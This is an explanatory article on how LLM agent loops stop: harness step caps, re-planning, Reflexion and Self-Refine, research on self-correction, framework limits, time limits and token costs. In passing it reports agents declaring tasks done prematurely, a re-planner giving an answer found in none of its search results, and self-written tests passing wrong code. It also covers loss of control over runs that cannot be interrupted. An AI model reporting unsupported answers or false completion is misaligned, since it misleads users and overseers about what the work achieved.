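# Termination and loss of control in LLM agent loops

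## What is an LLM agent loop, and what does it mean for it to stop?

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model chooses again. Coding assistants that edit a programmer's files and research assistants that search the web and write up what they find both work this way. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition the AI company Anthropic quotes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

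Many loops in ordinary software stop at a point that a programmer can find by reading the code. For example, a loop that prints a hundred names stops after the hundredth. An agent loop usually stops when the model's output takes a certain form, and the code does not determine whether or when that will happen.

### The parts and the loop

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model itself keeps no memory between calls, so its input must contain everything that should influence its output. The context window limits the combined length of the input and output, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

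A model by itself cannot open a file or send a message. Developers therefore list tools in its input, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The model can then output a tool call, a structured request (to read a certain file, for example) that another program can parse. This program, called the harness, assembles the model's input, sends it to the model, carries out the tool calls, adds their results to the text and enforces any limits its developers have set. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) similarly divides the work between the model, which proposes what to do next (the policy), and the surrounding architecture, which checks, executes, limits and records those proposals.

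The whole loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + task
steps = 0
while steps < MAX_STEPS:
    reply = model(context)
    steps = steps + 1
    context = context + reply
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)
    context = context + result
return "step limit reached"
```

A step is one pass through the `while` loop, with a model call and any tool call it requests. A run is everything the agent does from receiving a task until its loop ends.

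Suppose a user asks on what date a town council signed the contract for a footbridge, and the answer lies across two files, `contract.txt` and `minutes.txt`. A run might go like this:

| Step | Text the model receives | Model's output | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, the question, the two file names | A tool call to read `contract.txt` | Reads the file and appends its text, which puts the signing "at the spring meeting of 1987" |
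| 2 | All of the above, plus the contract | A tool call to read `minutes.txt` | Reads the file and appends its text, which dates the spring meeting to 14 April |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the minutes | "14 April 1987", with no tool call | Finds no tool call, returns the answer and leaves the loop |

The harness decides whether to continue the loop by checking the model's output for a tool call, so in practice the model's output determines when the loop stops. Codex's loop likewise repeats until the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user. Bolin notes that this message often answers the user's request but may only be a follow-up question.

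The harness in the example never checks the date. If `minutes.txt` had been missing, the model might have guessed the date, and the loop would have ended at the same line with a wrong answer. This is a premature stop, in which the loop ends with the task declared done when it is not. If the model had instead kept requesting `contract.txt`, the test would never have succeeded, and only the step limit in the `while` line would have ended the run.

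Each step of a long run also requires more input than the last, because the harness resends the accumulated text with every call. If every step adds about *k* tokens, the *n*th call carries about *nk* tokens, and the first *n* calls together carry about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends. OpenAI keeps the growth in computation closer to linear by reusing earlier work whenever the new input begins exactly as the old one did.

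Codex can continue a long run even though the text grows at every step and the context window is fixed. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for what has happened so far, and the loop continues.

### Where the design came from

The design owes most to ReAct, a prompting method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). ReAct interleaves chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, with the generation of actions, such as commands in a text game. Before that, researchers had mostly studied these two abilities of language models separately.

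In the paper's notation, an agent at time *t* has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the record of its observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and it picks its next action by a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", is added to the context and so shapes the next choice, but it doesn't affect the outside world or bring back an observation. In the footbridge example, a thought after step 1 might be "The contract names only a meeting, so the minutes should have the date."

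Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on question answering by giving PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples and three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On Fever, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9 per cent, compared with 58.9 for the same actions without thoughts and 56.3 for reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one article, it scored 27.4, above acting alone (25.7) but below reasoning alone (29.4). ReAct's gains were larger in a household text game and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained specially for those tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points.

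Agent loops had trouble stopping from the start. Yao and colleagues report a frequent error in ReAct in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and failed to get out of the cycle. They also capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, because more steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84 per cent of correct HotpotQA runs took seven steps, and only 1.33 per cent of correct Fever runs took five. In one variant, if a run reached the cap without an answer, the question went to a majority vote over many chains of thought. Nowaczyk credits ReAct with traces that people can read and audit, but warns that its tight loop "can still run away without limits".

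Later work disputes the reason for ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in tasks like the household game to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. If that is right, it is evidence against the written thoughts being a source of planning ability. It does not cast doubt on the cycle of action and observation, which is the part that matters for stopping.

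A person using an ordinary chatbot reads each answer and types the next prompt. The self-prompting agents of 2023 no longer needed a person between steps. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs released that spring, let a user type in one goal. The model then drew up its own subtasks, and the program fed them back as new prompts. Agent frameworks such as LangChain later made the loop a standard library component, often with a default limit, to which developers add their own tools and instructions. Many agents now run further loops inside this one to plan or to criticise their own drafts.

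### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

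Anthropic can observe only the net effect of faster models and parallel sub-agents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its task), which shorten turns, and more ambitious requests, which lengthen them. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may account for part of the decline. The data cover interactive sessions with one product, mostly for programming, and end in early 2026, so they exclude later models. Users may also still be supervising the agent during a long turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and even users with 750 previous sessions approve all actions automatically in only slightly more than 40 per cent of sessions.

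*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports "time horizons" of many hours. These measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each test task, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against that human time, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent may finish a five-hour task in far less than five hours, or take longer.

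OpenAI's count of "agent workdays" adds together the work of agents running in parallel, so it doesn't show how long any single agent ran before it stopped. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 such days per researcher per day, each consisting of eight hours of continuous work. That is about 45 hours of work in a 24-hour day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four simultaneously.

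### Three meanings of "does it stop?"

Whether an agent stops can be a question about termination, completion or interruption. Termination is about whether the loop ends after finitely many steps, even if the task isn't done. Completion is about whether it ends with the task done. Interruption is about whether a person or an outside program can halt or pause a run that has not ended by itself.

A loop can terminate even if the agent hasn't finished its task and nobody could have stopped it earlier. For example, a timer might start a question-answering agent at night, with a cap of seven steps, on a server that nobody on duty can reach. The agent searches, finds nothing useful and searches again, and the loop ends when it reaches the cap without an answer.

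Completion includes termination by definition, but it can occur without interruption. If the agent on that same server is asked the footbridge question, it returns the right date after three steps that nobody could have halted. An agent can also finish the work without ending the loop. For example, it may save the correct date to a file and then reread both documents indefinitely to make sure. The user has what he asked for, but the run has not reached completion because it has not terminated.

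It is common for an agent loop to be interruptible without having the other two properties. Anthropic's list of high-autonomy uses of its models includes agents that monitor email and alert operators to urgent messages. New email keeps arriving, so such an agent may never finish its task and may have no reason to leave its loop. Its owner can still end the loop at any time by switching the agent off.

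In Claude Code, new users interrupt about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent. The agent pauses to ask for clarification even more often. These pauses don't fit neatly under any of the three headings, because the loop has ended for the moment but the task is unfinished and nobody has halted the agent. The user's reply starts the loop again.

The ability to interrupt an agent bears most directly on loss of control, the condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop what a system does. Writers draw the boundaries of this condition differently. Even an agent with a step cap can be out of control until it reaches the cap.

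## How do planning and reflection add loops within the loop?

The agent in the footbridge example repeatedly decides which tool to call next. Many agents also write a plan before they act, revise their own drafts, or start a failed task over. Developers build each of these as another loop around or inside the basic one. Each added loop needs its own test for whether to continue, and the model's output often serves as that test.

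### Planning and re-planning

A plan-then-execute agent first asks the model for a list of plan steps and then works through the list. A plan step is an item such as "find the date of the spring meeting", and the agent may need several passes through the basic loop to carry it out. Most versions also re-plan, which means that the model rewrites the list after seeing each result. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute*, a tutorial for the company's agent framework, works roughly like this:

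```
plan = planner(task)
done = []
rounds = 0
while rounds < MAX_ROUNDS:
    result = executor(plan[0])      # a ReAct loop of its own
    done = done + [(plan[0], result)]
    decision = replanner(task, plan, done)
    if decision is an answer:
        return decision
    plan = decision
    rounds = rounds + 1
return "limit reached"
```

The counter `rounds` caps the number of repetitions, but below that cap the re-planner's output determines whether the run continues. The re-planner is another model call, and it must return either a response to the user, which ends the run, or a new plan, which starts another round. The code only checks which of the two it returned. LangChain's example allows 50 moves through the program's graph, or about two dozen rounds, since each round takes one move to execute and one to re-plan.

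The tutorial's sample run asks for the home town of the 2024 Australian Open winner. The agent soon identifies Jannik Sinner, but none of its searches finds the town. The re-planner then issues four plans in a row to consult his profile or a biography, two of them identically worded. Nothing in the code forces it to stop after the sixth round, but it does so and answers "Innichen, Italy", a place that appears in none of the recorded results.

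Developers accept this uncertainty because a fixed plan fails when its assumptions turn out to be wrong. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the design, calls a static plan "inherently brittle". *AdaPlanner* (2023) refined plans from feedback in the same year that the first self-prompting agents appeared. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), the planner rewrites the plan after every action because the contents of a web page can't be predicted. Re-planning helps on some measures and not others. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), one round of re-planning lowered the share of perfect matches with human plans from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

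Caps on re-planning vary widely. In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025), an assistant for analysing faulty computer chips stops after 15 steps. A game-playing agent in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gets three rounds per move, and the program records a failure if the agent hasn't answered by then. CloudWeGo's framework documentation, *Plan-Execute Agent*, combines two caps: ten rounds of executing and re-planning, and five model calls per plan step. Together they allow 50 executor calls. If a developer leaves out the per-step cap, it defaults to 20 and the total rises to 200.

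Plain code can also make the decision. In a guide from the software company Daytona, the model writes the plan once, and Python code then works through it. The code moves to the next step after a success, retries a failed step for up to `max_attempts` attempts in total, and stops at the end of the plan. Because no model call can lengthen the plan, *n* steps lead to at most *n* × `max_attempts` executions.

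An agent can get stuck re-planning even without a language model. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) studies path planning on maps that change over time. On three test maps, computing a plan took longer than the plan stayed valid in 0.6, 10.8 and 11.1 per cent of cases. In those cases, an agent that only re-planned could remain at its starting point forever. Those planners work in milliseconds, whereas a call to a language model often takes seconds, so an LLM agent in fast-changing surroundings could face the same problem.

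### Reflexion: trying again with written lessons

Reflexion adds a loop around the whole attempt. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built it from an actor, an evaluator and a model call that writes lessons:

1. The actor, for example a ReAct agent, attempts the task and leaves a record of its actions and observations.
2. The evaluator scores the record.
3. If the score is a pass, the loop ends.
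4. If not, a further model call reads the record and the score and writes a short lesson about what went wrong.
5. The harness stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts the next trial with the lesson in the actor's input.

The model's weights don't change, and the memory holds only the last one to three lessons. The number of trials controls how often the loop repeats. The evaluator determines whether another trial follows, so what counts as "done" depends on the evaluator the developers use.

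Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task. In ALFWorld, a household text game, a ReAct agent running on GPT-3 attempted 134 tasks. The game signals only whether a task is complete, so they wrote a rule by hand to detect failing attempts. The rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that restarted without writing down lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

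For 100 HotpotQA questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which a deployed agent would rarely have. The agent could retry until it had failed three times in a row. With GPT-4, the ReAct version's accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

On programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and the loop ended when a solution passed them all. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.1 to 91.0 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests. The loop stopped too early whenever a wrong solution passed all the agent's own tests, and 16.3 per cent of passing solutions were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval.

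They then removed parts of the design and tested it on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The bare model solved 60 per cent, and full Reflexion solved 68 per cent. Without the written lessons, the score fell back to 60 per cent. Without the tests, it fell to 52 per cent, below the bare model's score, because the agent could not tell when its code was already right, so it went through every iteration and damaged working solutions.

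Reflexion didn't always help. In the simulated web shop, Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving, and a weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26 per cent on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the design, but its evaluator scores the record after each action rather than after a whole trial, which places the reflection inside the actor's loop.

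### A writer and a critic

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it. With *x* for the task, *M* for the model, *p* for a prompt and ∥ for joining texts together, the procedure is:

- Draft: *y*₀ = *M*(*p*_gen ∥ *x*)
- Criticise: *fb*ₜ = *M*(*p*_fb ∥ *x* ∥ *y*ₜ)
- Test: if stop(*fb*ₜ, *t*) is true, return *y*ₜ
- Revise: *y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*_refine ∥ *x* ∥ *y*₀ ∥ *fb*₀ ∥ … ∥ *y*ₜ ∥ *fb*ₜ), then criticise again

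The stop function takes the round number *t* and the model's feedback, so either code or the model can end the loop. Code ends it when *t* reaches a set value, and the model ends it when its feedback contains a signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

Self-Refine raised the share of programs that GPT-4 made faster from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent, and evaluators' preference for its dialogue responses from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent. Its accuracy on mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The weak point was the feedback, which in ChatGPT's case amounted to "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of the maths problems. When an outside source identified wrong answers, the gain on mathematics exceeded five per cent.

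### Searching a tree of possible actions

A tree search keeps several lines of action open and returns to the more promising ones. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) has the language model both propose actions and predict the state that each would lead to. The most common algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four phases:

1. Selection: start from the present state and follow the most promising branch down to a state that the search has not yet explored further.
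2. Expansion: have the model propose several actions there, and add the resulting states to the tree.
3. Simulation: play one of these lines forward to an end, or estimate its value.
4. Back-propagation: carry the reward back up the branch, updating the average reward and visit count of every state on it.

During selection, as *SYMPHONY* (2026) sets out, the program picks the state *s* with the highest value of

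*Q̄*(*s*) + *c*√(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*))

where *Q̄*(*s*) is the state's average reward so far, *N*(*s*) its number of visits, *N*(*p*) the visits to its parent, and *c* a constant that sets the weight of exploration. Suppose *c* is 1 and the parent has had ten visits. A state with nine visits and an average reward of 0.6 scores about 1.11, while one with a single visit and a reward of 0.5 scores about 2.02. The program explores the second, although its reward so far is lower.

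Code alone decides whether the search continues, by counting iterations or computing time, because the search has no natural end. *GLIDE* (2026) explains that the mathematical guarantee that the search's estimates converge on the best policy assumes it tries every action infinitely often. Any real search therefore stops early, with whatever answer the tree favours at that point. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) extended tree search to agents that act. Backtracking is harmless when the states are predictions, but an agent that has sent an email cannot return to the state before it was sent.

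### Do models improve their answers without outside feedback?

A loop that relies on the model's own criticism works only if the model can recognise its errors. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether intrinsic self-correction (revision without new information) helps.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 95.5 to 91.5 and then to 89.0 per cent. The sample had 200 questions, so this was a net loss of 13 correct answers. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round.

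The same loop produced gains when Huang and colleagues stopped it as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so that the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5 then reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense test. Earlier successes, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, had also depended on answer keys. Some of Self-Refine's gains came from instructions that its feedback prompt contained but its first prompt left out. When the first prompt for a sentence-writing task included all the instructions, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

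*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, is zero. But Huang and colleagues had met both conditions with GPT-4-Turbo, using a prompt that presented the answer as possibly right or wrong. The model's GSM8K score still fell from 91.5 to 90.0 after two rounds of self-correction. The reply also covers only four models and gives no error bars.

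Work from 2025 suggests that models often fail to correct errors in their own output even when they are able to. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared errors in a model's own output with similar errors presented as someone else's. It found a "blind spot" for the model's own errors averaging 64.5 per cent, and inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some models to correct it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that models can recover from errors planted in their reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore moves the critic to a fresh session, where the draft is treated as outside input, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

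Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make its reflection more useful. In the eight reasoning models that *First Try Matters* (2025) examined, most reflection after the first candidate answer confirmed that answer. In most cases, less than 2 per cent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some apparent gains also have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most of the effect of a second pass in models of up to 12 billion parameters to reformatting answers so that the grading program could read them.

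How easily a model can check an answer helps explain these results. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. One revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 13.25 per cent of all its answers from right to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, improved on every benchmark, but only slightly where its first answers were already good.

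Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also gives a formula that explains why good models have more to lose:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

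Here *A* is the accuracy before revision, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With a recovery rate of 35 per cent and a harm rate of 2 per cent, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains 16.5 points, while one that starts at 95 per cent loses 0.15. Zhang cautions that the surviving records do not link every result to the configuration that produced it, so the counts are less certain than the formula.

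The best recent evidence for self-improvement comes from programming. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that closed models gained 10.4 to 14.8 percentage points on the hardest problems of a coding benchmark without outside feedback. Their method does much more than ask the model to review its answer. It generates varied candidates and selects among them using checks that the model creates. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck. When an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, self-criticism cannot supply the missing fact.

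### Testing the designs against formal rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (October 2026) tested several of these loops on the same 50 tasks in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described each task to the model in plain English and hid a formal version written in PDDL, a language that states what must hold before each action and what changes after it. In an example from *LASP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an agent may pick up a block only if nothing lies on it, it stands on the table and the agent's hand is empty. A program can check every action against such rules, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did not need another language model to judge the results.

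The study compared six prompting strategies and three agent architectures on four models, over 1,800 episodes. In the offline setting, the model had to write out a complete plan. In the online setting, an agent acted one call at a time and could inspect the state at any time, but breaking a rule ended the episode. The online setting is no harder in principle, because an agent can retrieve the whole description with four calls, plan as it would offline, and execute the plan within its budget.

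In practice, every model did worse online. The best offline combination, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 77.5 per cent of the 40 solvable tasks, while the best online one, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40 per cent. Online episodes averaged 5.8 actions and only 0.5 inspections of the state, and about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended in a rule violation.

The additional loops didn't close the gap:

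| Design | How the study limited it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Three rounds | At most 5 points above direct prompting, for about 5 times the tokens |
| Tree of Thoughts, a tree search over partial plans | Six levels, three continuations per partial plan, the best two kept | Below direct prompting for three of four models, for about 22 times the tokens |
| Reflexion | A budget of calls | Never better than ReAct |
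| ReAct with a critic | The same budget, with rejected proposals counted | Never better than ReAct |

With the critic, 15.0 per cent of episodes on solvable tasks used up the whole budget, compared with 0.6 per cent for plain ReAct, because every rejected proposal used up a call. Without that budget, the actor and the critic could have gone on proposing and rejecting.

Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 episodes. They made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable task impossible, once in 1,440 episodes. An agent that doesn't recognise that its task is impossible will continue until something else stops it.

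The comparison is weaker evidence against Reflexion than it appears. A rule violation ended the episode, so the agent never got the second trial that the original method depends on. It wrote lessons only after badly formed calls. Self-Refine's critic could report only mechanical faults, such as unknown names. All four models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, predate the current generation and were not trained for long reasoning. With 40 solvable tasks, an offline difference had to reach at least 25 points to remain significant after the statistical correction, and none did. The evidence for a drop from offline to online is stronger, since the drop appeared in all four models and all five task domains.

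### How the limits multiply

Developers can nest these designs. Suppose that `minutes.txt` is missing from the footbridge example and that a Reflexion-style agent with a re-planner searches the council's archive for it. Its developers have set four limits:

| Loop | Limit | What decides to continue below the limit | Most tool calls up to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in a plan step | 5 | The model | 5 |
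| Plan steps in a plan | 10 | Code, moving down the list | 50 |
| Plans in a trial | 4 | The re-planner, a model call | 200 |
| Trials | 3 | The evaluator | 600 |

The agent can therefore make 3 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 600 tool calls while searching for one date, although no single limit exceeds ten. This total excludes the model calls used to write plans, score trials and draw lessons.

If the developers remove the limit on re-planning, the maximum number of tool calls becomes 3 × *P* × 10 × 5 = 150*P*, where *P* is the number of plans per trial, and nothing in the code limits *P*. Each plan still ends after at most ten plan steps and 50 tool calls, but the re-planner can then issue another plan, which resets both counters. The cap of three trials doesn't help, because the harness checks it only when a trial ends, and the first trial may never end. A cap on total tool calls, with a counter that new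 plans and trials don't reset, would restore the bound.

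## What makes a running agent stop?

In the archive search, the harness counts tool calls and stops the run when the total reaches a cap. Most runs end earlier, when the model signals that it has finished. In other designs, a program outside the model, such as a test suite, checks the work and ends the run once the work passes.

| Who applies the rule | Typical rules | Why it may never take effect |
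|---|---|---|
| The model | Request no tool, output an agreed phrase, or call a "finish" tool | The model keeps requesting other tools |
| The harness | A cap on steps, time, tokens or money | The developer left it unset, or it covers only part of the loop |
| An outside check | The tests pass, or a score is high enough | The work never passes |

### Signals from the model

Codex ends its loop when the model's reply contains no tool call. *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK (a kit for building agents), adds the condition that the reply must be text of the type the developer specified. If the developer asked for a structured record and the model returns a malformed one, the SDK can raise an error. If the model hands the task to another agent, the loop continues with that agent.

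Some harnesses stop the agent when its reply contains an agreed phrase such as "TASK COMPLETE". This check is simple to write, but a model can easily trigger it by accident. For example, a model that writes "I will output TASK COMPLETE once the tests pass" would end the run before finishing the task.

A finish tool avoids that confusion because the model has to make a separate structured request. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026), a formal model of agent programs, treats such a tool as a function that returns its input unchanged, so calling it only ends the loop. One of Liu's examples is a coding assistant with a `terminate` tool and a cap of 20 steps. If the developer forgot to list `terminate`, the assistant would have no normal exit and would use all 20 steps. In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, the same omission does no harm because the framework's own code handles termination.

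Sometimes only the model's signal can end the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loop in the code that connects a project called bisheng to models from the company Moonshot. The loop repeats as long as the model's reply gives "tool_calls" as its reason for ending. Each web search adds the model's request and a tool message to the history, and the next call sends the longer history back to the model. The code's `break` statement exits only the inner loop over the tool calls in a single reply, and no counter or timeout limits the outer loop.

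### What the frameworks count

Agent frameworks provide built-in caps. Hou and colleagues list `max_iterations` in LangChain, a recursion limit in LangGraph (LangChain's library for building agents as graphs), `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_iter` in CrewAI, and termination conditions in AutoGen, another framework for teams of agents. The caps count different things, so a developer can't reuse a number from one framework in another.

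LangGraph limits a run by counting super-steps. In each super-step, the scheduler runs every node of the graph that is due, in parallel if there are several. The default limit is 25 super-steps in the JavaScript version. In a post on LangChain's forum, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50.

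Another forum member, pawel-twardziak, worked out the explanation from the source code. A model call takes one super-step, and so does a whole round of tool calls, however many run in parallel. The 60 tool calls fell into about 16 rounds, so the run used only 33 to 35 super-steps. A plain agent that makes *N* model calls uses one super-step to start, *N* for the model and *N* − 1 for the tools, or 2*N* in total. The default limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls.

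Code that a developer adds can also use up the allowance. With one hook (code that the framework runs at a set point) before every model call and another at the start of the run, a limit of 50 allows 16 model calls instead of 25. Adding a hook to keep a log can therefore shorten the agent's longest possible run even if the limit stays the same.

The limit in force may differ from the one in the developer's code. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, one LangGraph user, rkauf, reported setting the limit to 100, which worked locally, but the hosted version still stopped at 25, earlier than intended. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs can reach the default limit even when nothing is wrong, and shows developers how to raise it to 1,000. A limit that high still ends an endless loop, but only after the agent has done a great deal of work.

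Pawel-twardziak advises developers to count what they want to control. His example allows 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, with a recursion limit of 200 as a backstop for programming errors. These narrower caps are optional. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can limit model calls within one run or across all runs of a conversation, but both limits are unset by default.

### What happens at the limit

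A limit can raise an error, return a substitute answer or block an action while the loop goes on:

| Limit | Default behaviour | What a developer can choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph's recursion limit | Raises an error | Watch the remaining steps and return the last state before the limit |
| `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK | Raises an error | Return a prepared answer |
| LangChain's cap on model calls | Ends the run | Raise an error |
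| LangChain's cap on tool calls | Blocks further calls to the tool, and the run continues | Raise an error, or end the run with an explanation |

By default, LangChain doesn't stop the agent when it blocks a tool call. It returns an error message and leaves the model to end the run. The model can keep generating calls to the blocked tool despite these messages, and each attempt uses another model call. The developer therefore needs either a cap on model calls as well or one of the stricter settings.

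An error makes it obvious that the run did not finish, but it can lose the work done so far. When LangGraph raises its recursion error, the calling program doesn't receive the messages and results the agent had accumulated. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* demonstrates this with two nodes, "decision" and "action", that call each other until the error occurs. The remedy is to store the number of remaining steps in the graph's state, so the program can check it and leave the cycle before reaching the limit. A developer could use the last step or two to have the model write an answer from what it has found.

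The program can also save the state after every super-step. Pawel-twardziak points out that the recursion error then becomes a pause, because the program can resume the same conversation with a higher limit. But if it resumes automatically after every error, the limit no longer bounds the total number of super-steps, so the program needs a second counter for the resumptions.

An agent can return a prepared answer when it reaches its turn limit. In OpenAI's example, an agent limited to three turns returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." A person can understand this message, but the SDK returns it in the same `final_output` field as a real answer, so a program that reads only that field could treat the stopped run as complete.

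None of these behaviours undoes what the agent has already done. If the limit takes effect after the agent has edited three of five files, the three edits remain.

### Time limits

A step counter cannot advance while a tool call hangs, so an agent with a limit of 20 steps might stay on its second step forever. File searches in LangChain's Deep Agents, a ready-made harness, could hang on large directory trees until a July 2026 release made them return partial results instead.

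According to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), LangGraph has let developers set time limits on individual asynchronous Python nodes since May 2026. A hard limit caps the total time of one attempt. An idle limit restarts whenever the node makes progress, so it does not stop a node that keeps producing output. When either limit expires, LangGraph discards anything the attempt wrote to the graph's state and applies the retry policy.

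If a node has a limit of 60 seconds per attempt and is allowed three attempts, one visit to it can last three minutes, plus any waiting between attempts. The loop may also visit the same node again. To limit the length of the whole run, the developer needs a clock that starts with the run and continues through retries.

How well a time limit works also depends on when the harness checks the clock. Pawel-twardziak describes a 30-second deadline that the program checks before each model call. If the fourth call begins at 29 seconds and takes two minutes, the program doesn't detect the missed deadline until the call returns.

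### Why a step cap is not a cost cap

*Max Iterations Exceeded*, by the software company Narrative, describes the company's cap on model calls as both a safety net and a "cost ceiling". The cap does limit cost, but the limit may be far higher than the developer expects, because later calls process more text than earlier ones.

Suppose the first call reads 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500. The first figure is realistic, since a default turn in Deep Agents has 1,895 input tokens, down from 5,395 before the July release. If the first call reads *a* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *n* calls read

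*an* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. For 20 calls this is 40,000 + 285,000 = 325,000 tokens. A developer who multiplied the first call by 20 would expect 40,000. Doubling the cap to 40 calls raises the total to 1.25 million, nearly four times as much.

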